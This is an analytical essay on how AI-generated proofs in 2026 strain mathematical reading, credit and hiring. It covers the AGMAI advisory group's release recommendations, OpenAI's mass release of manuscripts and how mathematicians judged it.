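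*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines how well formal proofs use lemmas. An author who needs the same argument ten times can prove it once as a lemma and then cite it, which shortens the proof and often reveals its structure. AI-written proofs achieved only 31 per cent of the available shortening, compared with 73 per cent in mathlib, the main Lean library. Among proofs that didn't use automatic tools, the gap was smaller but still clear, at 55 per cent compared with 86 per cent.

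Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, paired 135 of OpenAI's October papers with human papers from top journals in the same fields. They tracked which words appeared together in a sentence. If three separate sentences link "odd" with "square", "square" with "remainder", and "odd" with "remainder", the links form a triangle with a hole, which closes when a sentence uses all three words. A text gets a low score if it has few such holes and they close quickly, while randomly shuffled words score 1 on average. The median score was 0.58 for the human papers and 0.72 for OpenAI's, and the human paper scored lower in 126 of the 135 pairs.

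Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge that differences in writing style could explain this, and it isn't clear that a low score makes a paper easier to understand. The comparison was also rather unfair to the AI, since the human papers had been through referees and editors and OpenAI's had not. The comparison with mathlib has the same problem, because its contributors repeatedly tidy up one another's proofs. These studies are therefore fairly good evidence for Cohn's claim that AI proofs arrive less finished than published human ones, but they don't show that AI can't do better.

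### What changes if AI learns to explain

M. Levent Doğan asks in Proofs and Prompts why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and yet stay bad at explaining them. Computers can't certify a good explanation the way they can certify a proof, but that is only a reason to expect slower progress, and models have improved at many other things that are hard to measure.

*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that software can easily turn a formal proof into ordinary sentences, but argues that those sentences will still only certify the result, because explaining it requires knowing the mathematical context and the intended readers. The distinction is sensible, but the prediction that AI won't manage this in the foreseeable future looks risky after a year in which AI proved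 so many other predictions wrong.

AI-written text may not be the best way for machines to help readers. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a tool that links each part of a written proof to a formal version, so readers can explore how the steps depend on one another. In a small user study, people who used the tool answered comprehension questions better than people who read the proof without it. An instructor who compared the participants' descriptions of the proofs also preferred those written with the tool. A formal proof can therefore help readers if they have a good tool for exploring it.

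Tao sees a less obvious danger, that AI could make a proof too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a paper by Jean Bourgain, whose work was notoriously hard to read. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually sought them out. But Tao became one of the best mathematicians in the world, and less determined readers may have given up on Bourgain.

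A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* notes that researchers gain skill and experience while looking for a proof, and that some of this reaches readers through choices of order and notation. When a model finds the proof, no person gains that experience. A clear explanation could still pass on the main idea, but no one at the next conference would have spent a year thinking about it.

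### How long it would take to read 700 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October. If each needs three readers, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's memory or judgment, and each reader spends 40 hours on it, clearing the backlog would take roughly 700 × 3 × 40 = 84,000 hours, or about 47 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. Thurston's figure of a few hours or days was for a well-written paper in the reader's own field, so 40 hours, a full working week, seems reasonable for a badly written one.

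| Scenario | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 700 manuscripts, 40 hours per reader | 84,000 | 47 |
| Clear explanations, 8 hours per reader | 16,800 | 9 |
| Clear explanations, but five times as many manuscripts | 84,000 | 47 |
| Only the best tenth of the 700, 40 hours per reader | 8,400 | 5 |

The reading would take one mathematician 47 years, a whole career, but if 1,000 mathematicians shared it, each would spend 84 hours, or about two weeks. It would be harder to find three people for each manuscript who know the field, care about the result and have the time. The estimate also covers only reading, not the talks, simplifications and textbooks, which take much longer.

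If the guess of eight hours is roughly right, clear explanations would cut the work by four fifths. The work can't fall to zero if Cohn is right that readers have to reconstruct ideas for themselves. The blogger dynomight (2026), who does mathematical research, also thinks in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that the need to understand limits the pace, but that people could go a lot faster with AI than they do now. The current gain, dynomight estimates, is about 50 per cent.

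The third row is worrying because if the same technology that makes proofs five times quicker to read also produces five times as many, mathematicians save no time. Reading a batch like October's every month would take 560 people working full-time at 40 hours per manuscript, or 112 at eight hours. Eventually mathematicians will have to choose what to read, and choosing well may save more time than better writing. AI could also help them choose by finding duplicates or pointing out the few proofs that contain a new method.

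### Projects to make AI proofs readable

Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has set up ProofForum, a website where anyone can post a proof written by AI. He describes it as a sort of GitHub for proofs (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*). Others can then point out gaps, add references, explain the main idea or eventually certify that the argument seems correct. Researchers could also check the site before paying a model to work on a problem that another model has already solved.

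Trombetti doesn't think putting everything in Lean would be enough, because mathematicians also want to know which assumption is crucial to a proof and what might generalise. He calls the missing step "humanization". He thinks someone who turns 50 pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument has made a real intellectual contribution. The site is meant to make such contributions visible.

Other projects give AI a larger role. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* would bring many people together online to simplify known theorems and attack new problems. AI would manage the discussion and suggest ideas. The project builds on the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians solved problems together in public.

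Tao would ask more of authors. He suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with proper attribution, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This rule would keep many unread proofs out of journals. It would also exclude some that are correct and useful, so it would work best alongside a place like ProofForum, where such proofs could be kept until someone explains them.

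ProofForum could easily become another pile of unread papers, because posting a proof takes far less time than reading and explaining one. Trombetti has already posted several AI solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail, partly to see whether anyone would read them. The site will reduce the backlog only if enough people use it to read and explain proofs.

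## Whether mathematics rewards the wrong work

Mathematicians earn little credit for explaining other people's proofs, and some critics of the declaration think the medalists should have addressed that first. In their view, universities and journals were rewarding the wrong work long before AI companies took an interest in mathematics.

### Doğan on publish or perish

M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists that mathematics is about understanding, but objects in Proofs and Prompts that its institutions have always rewarded producing papers. Hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building such institutions and then blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what the institutions reward. Doğan also sees no reason to have expected a corporation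 to share mathematicians' goals, and thinks mathematicians look naive when they complain that it doesn't.

The companies may still be doing harm, but Doğan's argument works better as advice because it identifies something mathematicians can change themselves. A mathematics department can stop counting papers without OpenAI's permission, just as the officials in Hanoi could have stopped paying for rats' tails at any time.

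Doğan thinks the medalists wasted a great chance to push for this. They were well placed to do it because they had succeeded under the existing rules, so nobody could have accused them of wanting easier ones for themselves. Even if a week was too short to agree on new hiring criteria, they could have added a sentence asking mathematicians to examine their own rewards.

### Pachter on how the profession treats its members

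Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, replied the day after the declaration appeared. The medalists had called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, to be nurtured with great care. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies don't share this goal but thinks that the profession doesn't either. Most of the examples are people whose work underlies the study of the Navier–Stokes equations and related problems:

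- Juliusz Schauder earned a doctorate in 1923, but antisemitism kept him out of university posts and he taught at a high school. When the Nazis came to power he asked mathematicians around the world for help, and many declined. The Germans murdered him.
- Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that two-dimensional flows stay smooth. She was on the shortlist for that year's Fields Medal but didn't win. The committee didn't decide purely on merit, since it dropped the favourite, Friedrich Hirzebruch, because he seemed to need no further encouragement.
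- Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard when she looked for jobs that "people did not hire women". Universities that wanted her husband cited rules against nepotism, which she later couldn't find.
- Cathleen Morawetz once raised the shortage of women in mathematics with the American Mathematical Society. Saunders Mac Lane answered that mathematics was a very difficult subject.
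- Julia Robinson, known for her work on Hilbert's tenth problem, lived with a similar nepotism rule at Berkeley. The department appointed her only after the National Academy of Sciences had elected her in 1976.

These stories show that the profession has often treated people terribly. They are weaker evidence that it rewards the wrong work, because most concern discrimination, and a department that counted papers fairly would have hired Uhlenbeck. Mathematicians can also fall short of their own ideal and still be right that somebody else is making things worse.

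Another of Pachter's examples is closer to the medalists' concern. Three years after he arrived at Berkeley, the department lost an important grant from the US National Science Foundation because it had mentored its students poorly. This suggests that funders can use grants to reward good supervision if they choose to look at it.

### Why the old rewards worked while proofs were scarce

The medalists could answer that a flawed system may do a tolerable job as long as results are hard to get. Christoph Brune and Tim van Erven, who lead the Dutch group AIM, describe this history in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), a draft published in November. They write that journals, careers, prizes and PhD programmes grew up around rewarding correct proofs of hard results, which were rare and took a lot of work.

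A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants are excellent mathematicians. Before AI, 12 of those 20 have proved an important theorem, and so have 4 of the other 80. A committee that hires someone with a theorem therefore chooses an excellent mathematician 75 per cent of the time. Suppose that everyone then gets a strong model, and 18 of the excellent applicants and 48 of the others now have a theorem. Using the same rule, the committee chooses an excellent mathematician only 27 per cent of the time, even though more of the excellent applicants have a theorem than before.

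So Doğan and the medalists can both be right, because the companies made the old rule unreliable but only mathematicians can replace it. Collas had suggested in August that AI had "called a bluff", because universities had long paid for theorems as if they were the product and had never worked out how to pay for understanding. He also points out that publication counts had already stopped measuring what they were meant to, but that AI companies are doing something new when they advertise solved problems, because they are selling the measure as a product, which the people inflating publication counts were not.

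The old rewards had drawbacks even when proofs were scarce. David Bessis's unwritten theorem and Thurston's experience with foliations both suggest that the system was better at getting theorems proved than at getting them explained.

### How mathematicians earn credit, and what AI does to it

Etingof and Gerovitch call the existing system an "ownership culture". Mathematicians compete to prove a theorem first, and the winner has a lasting claim to it, which others respect by citing the paper. They earn jobs, prizes and reputations through the publication lists that record these claims. Recommendation letters add the opinion of people who know the field. AI weakens claims to theorems, publication lists and recommendation letters as evidence of ability, though not equally.

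Priority has lost the most value as a sign of ability. Coming first used to suggest that someone had seen what other experts had missed. But when three groups proved Feige's conjecture almost at once, a committee could learn very little from the order about which group was better. Whoever finishes first in such cases may just have had earlier access to a model or more money for tokens.

Priority also gives people a reason to hurry. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, calls the result a prisoner's dilemma. Two applicants might each obtain a proof of the same theorem from a model, and each can post it today or spend three weeks making it readable. Posting today wins the credit if the other applicant waits, and avoids losing it if the other posts today too. Both therefore post today, so neither gains an advantage and readers get two bad papers. Harlev, a PhD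 student at Cornell, felt this pressure after using AI to solve an open problem about queues. Harlev and a supervisor spent three weeks looking for the right idea behind the proof, and partway through Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first.

Publication lists become longer and less informative. Harlev says monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the fields most affected, such as combinatorics. He doesn't know how much of this is low-quality work. Even a good result is now weaker evidence of an applicant's ability. GPT-5.6 proved a fairly well-known conjecture about queues with several servers for Harlev in a single attempt, and an applicant who understood much less about queues could have asked it the same question.

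A hiring committee can't read hundreds of applicants' papers, so it relies on journalsʼ referees to have read them. But Scientific American reported that by June, editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Young mathematicians need a job within a few years, so as refereeing slows, more of the papers they list in their applications will not have been fully refereed.

Letters remain the most reliable evidence, at least when the writer has worked with the applicant. A supervisor who has watched a student at a blackboard every week for four years knows what the student can do alone. Someone who knows the applicant mainly through papers is no better able to judge this than the committee. Etingof and Gerovitch therefore want letters to be based on substantial personal contact and committees to rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations.

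### What the Harvard summit proposed

The most detailed proposals for reform come from Harvard's research summit of 22 and 23 October. Its 32 participants, from universities, government and industry, agreed on ten main recommendations. They divided into five working groups, which covered evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI companies.

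The Harvard CMSA report accepts much of Doğan's diagnosis. According to the report, producing theorems has for decades been "the principal measure of mathematical achievement" in hiring and promotion. It calls on mathematicians to stop placing primary value on being the first to prove a result, especially if AI tools could have supplied the argument with little work. What deserves credit will change as the tools change, the report argues, but the test should always be what people need in order to understand mathematics better.

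The participants would reward several kinds of work that a publication list tends to hide:

- exposition that simplifies an argument or reveals new structure, including turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics
- new questions, conjectures and research directions
- formal proofs and the upkeep of shared libraries, with experts in each subject guiding the work
- broad and deep knowledge, even when it hasn't yet led to a theorem
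- independent proofs and meaningful partial progress that AI has overtaken
- new ways of using AI in research, and leadership in the community.

Departments would need new evidence to judge this work. The participants suggest that applicants might submit a statement about communication, an explanatory video or examples of writing for different audiences. Deep expertise would remain central, but recommendation letters would cover the wider range of contributions. Departments should also use these broader criteria when they admit graduate students and hire postdocs.

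The participants also want to preserve ways of contributing that don't depend on AI. This would be hard if committees judged people by the number of theorems they prove, because someone who works without AI will usually prove fewer. It is more realistic if committees examine what a person understands, because a slow worker can still do well by that standard.

The list is so broad that it leaves the hardest decisions to each department. A committee with one job to fill may have to choose between someone who wrote a superb survey and someone who maintained a formal library for three years. The participants don't say how much different kinds of work should count, only that their relative merits are changing rapidly.

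### How much an AI-assisted theorem should count

Mathematicians disagree about how committees should value theorems that AI helped to prove. Etingof and Gerovitch would value them as much as any others, because they think a committee should assess mathematicians and not where their theorems came from. Guo (2026), who teaches at Renmin University of China, proposes nearly the opposite in *Evaluating mathematical merit*. Guo would give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. Credit would go to indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or creating a concept.

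A student might spend a year proving a lemma that a model can prove in an hour. Under Guo's rule, the lemma earns no credit. Etingof and Gerovitch would count it, but would care more about how well the student discusses it in an interview. The Harvard participants would give credit for the expertise the student gained.

Guo's rule removes any reason to pass off a model's work as one's own, since that part gets no credit either way. But a committee would have to run models on every paper to apply it, and the result would depend on when it ran them. A proof that needed a human in March might get no credit by October. The Harvard participants' exception for arguments that AI can supply with little work has a milder version of the same problem. Etingof and Gerovitch's rule is much easier to apply, but it rewards whoever uses the most AI unless committees also give theorems less weight overall.

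### What a department can do alone

The Harvard participants urge departments to act now on whatever they can. Some proposals need only a new job advertisement, while others depend on people departments don't control.

| Proposal | What one department can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept research statements without future plans | Say so in its advertisement | Stop other universities asking for the plans |
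| Ask for communication statements or videos | Add them to the application | Spare applicants a different set for every university |
| Hold longer interviews and discussions | Start with its next shortlist | Give its staff more hours |
| Count exposition and formal libraries towards promotion | Rewrite its own criteria | Persuade university committees and outside letter writers |
| Stop favouring the first proof | Ignore priority when hiring | Change what journals publish and prizes reward |
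| Build shared repositories | Let staff spend time on them | Pay for and maintain them for decades |

The fifth row matters most, and it requires most of the field to change. A student who expects to apply to 50 departments won't spend a year on exposition because one of them values it. Harlev nevertheless thinks the situation is too urgent to wait for consensus, and that each department, journal and conference should decide what to encourage, announce it and start rewarding it this hiring season. Small journals can act fastest, and Harlev expects agreement to emerge as others copy and correct them.

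Some evidence suggests that a partial change can be enough. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes a practice already common in Europe, where applicants attach three papers of their choice and the committee reads them. A fourth paper then counts for almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to post a hasty AI proof unless it would be among their three best. Every committee Huiberts has sat on used this format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did, so the practice is far from universal. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has had stable employment, but one successful career is weak evidence that young mathematicians can safely rely on this practice.

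### Rules that have already changed

Several large funders had limited the counting of papers before AI became good at mathematics. The German and Dutch research agencies, the DFG and the NWO, judge an applicant's record by a few attached publications, according to Huiberts, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Britain applies the same principle in its national evaluation of universities. Many institutions have also signed DORA, a declaration against judging researchers by the journals they publish in. Huiberts has found that mentioning this commitment quickly silences colleagues who still count papers. The European examples weaken Doğan's claim that institutions have always rewarded output, but they support the underlying point by showing that institutions can choose differently.

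The recent changes that Harlev lists come from machine learning. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* now gives more weight to clear writing in its acceptance decisions and limits how many papers an author can submit in a year. The conference ICLR has also introduced submission quotas for 2027. A quota gives authors a reason again to hold back weak papers, since each submission uses a slot that could go to a better one. Quotas could work in mathematics too, although authors could turn to other journals unless many adopted them.

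Other funders have offered new money without changing how anyone judges credit. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. It will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). This rewards work that usually goes unrewarded, but a reviewing grant helps a young mathematician's career only if hiring committees respect it. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, saw no consensus on credit by late October. Torres also noted the awkward fact that the companies are helping to pay for workshops on standards that will apply to their own tools.

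### Time, gaming and favouritism

The Harvard participants admit that their changes may add to professors' workload, at least temporarily. If 300 people apply for a job with three papers each, and a careful reading takes two hours per paper, reading everything would take 1,800 hours, a full working year. Reading only the papers of a shortlist of 20 would take 120 hours, or 24 for each member of a committee of five, which is a lot but feasible. The committee would still need a quick way to cut 300 applicants to 20, and the obvious one is the publication list. The reform would then do little for people whose best work isn't on that list.

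Applicants can also game the new measures. A model can draft a communication statement, write a survey or propose 50 conjectures. If a committee counted lines of formal proof, it would soon receive millions. Exposition is particularly easy to game. Etingof and Gerovitch disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of the essay in which they recommend judging mathematicians partly on communication. A live discussion is much harder to fake because the applicant has to answer unexpected questions. It is therefore the best protection against gaming, but it also takes up the most faculty time.

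Pachter's examples point to a more serious danger. Uhlenbeck lost jobs because committees used their own judgement about who belonged in a mathematics department and judged badly, not because they relied too much on publication lists. If committees give more weight to interviews, personal contact and letters from people who know the applicant well, they will have more room for this kind of prejudice, and students with well-connected supervisors will benefit. Departments could reduce the risk by asking every applicant the same questions and writing down the criteria beforehand, but a publication list has the advantage that an outsider can point to it.

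Mathematicians also have to justify their work to the people who fund it. Collas cites a study that credited the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of value and 4.2 million jobs in Britain in 2023. Such studies measure the economic activity that mathematics makes possible, and none estimates the value of understanding. A department that hires people for what they understand will still have to explain to its university why it has produced fewer papers.

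Better rewards may not change what mathematicians want to do. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes that he enjoys rediscovering known ideas but feels an additional happiness when an idea seems to be new. At an MIT panel in November, reported in WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Bryna Kra said that it shouldn't matter who is first. Michael Hopkins of Harvard replied that mathematicians can give up priority, "but people are going to want to be pioneers". Kra thought they could be pioneers in other ways, for instance by communicating how a proof came about. Since many respondents to the MIT survey didn't want a career built on explaining machine proofs, departments that reward this work may attract different people.

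## What followed the call to act

The medalists addressed the declaration's last sentence to mathematicians, AI companies and society at large. OpenAI was the first company to respond. Within ten days, it approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board.

### How AGMAI began

The mathematicians didn't want to sit on a board that belonged to OpenAI. They formed an independent group with the company's agreement and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog on 21 September. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," Melanie Matchett Wood, a member, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

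Three of the nine members, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, have won the Fields Medal, and Ulrike Tillmann is a vice-president of the IMU. The others are Wood, Ravi Vakil, Nikhil Srivastava, Camillo De Lellis and François Charles. All nine hold posts in Western Europe or the United States, and none is a student or postdoc.

Members of AGMAI are unpaid. They publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but they have no say in what a company then does. Hairer says that nobody else takes part in their conversations and that members have signed nothing limiting what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study helps with computing, legal questions and communications. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of a report in The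 Verge, some mathematicians, including a member of the group, described its creation as confusing.

Hairer had signed the declaration, and describes OpenAI's approach as a response to it. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) gives four reasons for accepting:

1. Companies had been putting famous results on their own websites with very poor scholarship. Mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards.
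2. AI has already changed mathematical research. Mathematicians can deal with many of the consequences among themselves, but it makes no sense to refuse on principle to talk to the companies.
3. OpenAI had made an effort to engage, however late and small. Turning it down would have made it easy for the company to portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.
4. The declaration called on AI companies to address these problems urgently. It would have been hypocritical to sign it and then avoid the first chance to talk to one of them for fear of criticism.

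Most of this would hold even if OpenAI ignored all the advice. Hairer accepts that it might, and expects companies to use the group's statements for publicity. He also admits that nine people can't be a representative sample of a profession with such strong and varied opinions.

Jerome Buzzi commented below the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested "in the slightest". OpenAI employs mathematicians, so ignorance of the norms was probably not its main problem. But an employee's advice usually stays inside the company, whereas anyone can read AGMAI's recommendations and compare a release with them.

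### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its members published their conclusions on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. They write that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, which could mean less than half. In the survey, AGMAI also asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. The recommendations therefore fit a mass release better than a single famous theorem.

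The members first ask AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. Peter Woit of Columbia University called this "a strong demand" in *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post that welcomed the recommendations. The demand is narrower than a ban on using AI to solve open problems. A company could meet it by releasing a model before trying it on the Hodge conjecture, so that everyone could start at the same time. This would remove the companies' head start, but AI could still solve problems that students would otherwise have worked on.

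The rest of the document advises companies that carry on anyway. A company can therefore follow most of the advice, and say so publicly, while ignoring the request that the members put first.

If a mathematician fully understands a company's paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI says the usual customs apply: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, AGMAI asks the company to do much more of the work before release. Its members think language models make it easy to improve a first draft substantially, so the company should use them to search the literature for related ideas and to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. They concede that the models may not reach the standard expected of people, but they still want the company to do its best and to help pay for mathematicians to finish the work.

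Other requests would help outsiders check the results. The papers should go into a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. Where possible, each paper should come with a formal proof and a separate file containing the statement to be proved, so that a program can confirm that the proof establishes that statement and not an easier one. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

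AGMAI also wants companies to report failures. A company that announces ten solved problems may have had its model attempt 12 problems or 4,000. Mathematicians should expect the model to solve most problems of that kind in the first case and almost none in the second, but the ten proofs look the same either way. Readers therefore need to know how many problems the model tried and how the company chose them.

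The last requests concern what happens after release. Companies should fund the work of understanding their results, but existing nonprofits should distribute the money, and mathematicians should decide how the work develops.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On the day AGMAI introduced itself, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field. For the next 15 days, other mathematicians knew that many problems had been solved but mostly not which ones. A student could have spent that time on a problem OpenAI had already solved, which is a good reason for AGMAI to want results released quickly.

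OpenAI's release came a week after the recommendations. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to the model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

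OpenAI handled two results differently. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium Problem. The other describes a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a person edited the paper on it to make it more readable. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave a much stronger result.

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. It followed some recommendations much more closely than others:

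| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test advanced problems on models others can't use | Gave about 4,000 problems to a model it had not released | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published them 15 days after announcing more than 100 solutions | Mostly |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Published papers that Huiberts criticised for lacking proper attribution | Poorly |
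| Write readable, conventional papers | Supplied a write-up of every result, but Calegari called them "atrociously written" | Poorly |
| Use an independent repository that records changes | Used its own repository on GitHub, but kept earlier versions public and gave each paper a citation block | Partly |
| Publish the prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and an average computing time | Partly |
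| Supply formal proofs where possible and state what is missing | Supplied many Lean proofs and warned that papers without one could contain errors | Mostly |
| Explain how it chose problems and how many attempts failed | Gave the total number of problems | Partly |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Pledged $5 million for a programme run by the Simons Foundation | Mostly |

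OpenAI did best on requests it could meet with a few sentences, some money or a computer check, and worst on attribution and exposition, the two that require judgment about other people's work and about what readers know. A week was very little time to improve 722 manuscripts, though the company had known about many of the results for longer. AGMAI had asked for both speed and careful preparation, and didn't say how long a company should wait for better papers.

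If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems it tried. That rate is impressive for open problems, though the model failed on most of them. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, nobody can tell what the rate would be for the questions mathematicians care about most.

OpenAI did not promise to stop testing problems after AGMAI asked companies to stop, and it isn't clear whether it did. The company counted more than 100 solved problems on 21 September and 372 families on 6 October, but it may have been counting different things. It could also have been selecting from results it already had.

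### How mathematicians judged the release

Constantin reports that AGMAI called the release the "beginning, not the completion". The group also warned that research on internal models could create "a two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. One mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that OpenAI had checked all the results properly.

The doubt was reasonable. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to EconoTimes. A sign mistake in one had undermined an argument and a construction, and the other two depended on that paper. Three out of 722 is a very low error rate, but it was only a minimum, since few people can have read many of the papers by then. The withdrawal also shows why AGMAI wanted a public record of changes, where anyone who had started building on one of the three papers could find out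 what had gone wrong.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the whole release on 7 October. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, and it called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central premise, that companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models.

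The complaint about legitimacy is the strongest of these. Hairer had predicted that companies would use AGMAI's name in this way, and readers who see that OpenAI consulted nine eminent mathematicians may well assume that they approved. The complaint that nobody asked for the work is weaker, because mathematicians usually prove theorems without being asked. AHM also leaves out that AGMAI wanted companies to publish significant results they already had. Once OpenAI had the proofs, keeping them secret would have been worse for anyone still working on the same problems.

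Rikab Gambhir, the physicist who satirised the release, compared it to the library that Jorge Luis Borges imagined in 1941, which contains every possible book. The library holds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but also countless false ones, and readers have no way of telling them apart. In Gambhir's version, OpenAI generates the books and leaves mathematicians the tedious work of checking which are correct. The comparison doesn't fit papers with sound Lean proofs, since a computer can pick those out. It works better for the task of understanding the papers. Three mathematicians who each spent a week on a manuscript would together spend 120 hours, about 40 times as long as the model had spent on an average result.

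### The $15 million effort

On 15 October the Simons Foundation announced initiatives to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation committed a total of $15 million in money and resources. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's share is $5 million and that the announcements don't specify the other two amounts. Researchers will submit proposals, and the foundation will oversee the awards, which can pay for workshops, conferences and the evaluation of results. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give successful applicants access to AI tools and computing power.

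OpenAI's pledge is probably the clearest case of a company doing something that AGMAI recommended, since AGMAI had asked companies for this kind of funding on 29 September. Euronews presented the pledge as an attempt to solve OpenAI's "mathematician backlash problem", and the backlash may well have influenced the amount. But OpenAI had already said when it released the papers, before AHM condemned them, that it would pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes.

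OpenAI's $5 million pledge would pay mathematicians about $60 an hour, a plausible rate, for the 84,000 hours that three careful readings of each manuscript might take. That would leave nothing for talks, simplified proofs or textbooks, or for the results that companies have published since. The pledge is meant to help mathematicians understand hundreds of OpenAI's results, but it is of the same order as the "millions of dollars" that the company's executives said the Navier–Stokes effort alone had cost.

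The foundation's control of the awards meets AGMAI's condition that companies shouldn't direct the work. But a mathematician who relies on computing time from OpenAI or Anthropic to study those companies' proofs has some reason not to offend them, even if the foundation chose the project.

OpenAI had already offered wider access as part of its answer to critics. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied the company's August results, mentioned an initiative to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. This could help researchers who can't afford a subscription, especially those funded by poor universities. But it doesn't remove the two-tier system that worries AGMAI, because the August, September and October results came from models that OpenAI had not released.

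### How companies released later results

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October went better. Three leading specialists studied OpenAI's proof at the company's request, and other researchers were simplifying it within days. This is close to what AGMAI had in mind, but it was one result that hundreds of people urgently wanted to understand. OpenAI could not easily have found three such experts for each of October's 372 families.

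OpenAI wasn't alone in ignoring AGMAI's first request, which asked all AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic's own refutation, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, 17 days after the request.

Google DeepMind's best-known lapse, the delay of more than a year in publishing AlphaProof's methods, began in 2024, two years before AGMAI existed.

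Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups comes closer to AGMAI's standard, because the company also provided a map of the proof and reported the errors it found in earlier papers. But Axiom had an easier task than a company with a new theorem, because mathematicians had already found the main ideas and it was clear whom to credit.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. Alpöge posted it on a personal website on 20 November, as code rather than a traditional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Anyone could run the code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that by the next day the proof had the backing of the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which support Lean and its library. It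 is hard to see what more AGMAI could have asked for on verification.

Alpöge also described how the proof came about. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Readers can learn more from his account about how the proof was developed than they could about most of OpenAI's October papers, which began with a single prompt.

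The release did much worse on readability. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about 55 years. Abandoning the draft was sensible, since a document nobody can read would have met AGMAI's request for a write-up only formally.

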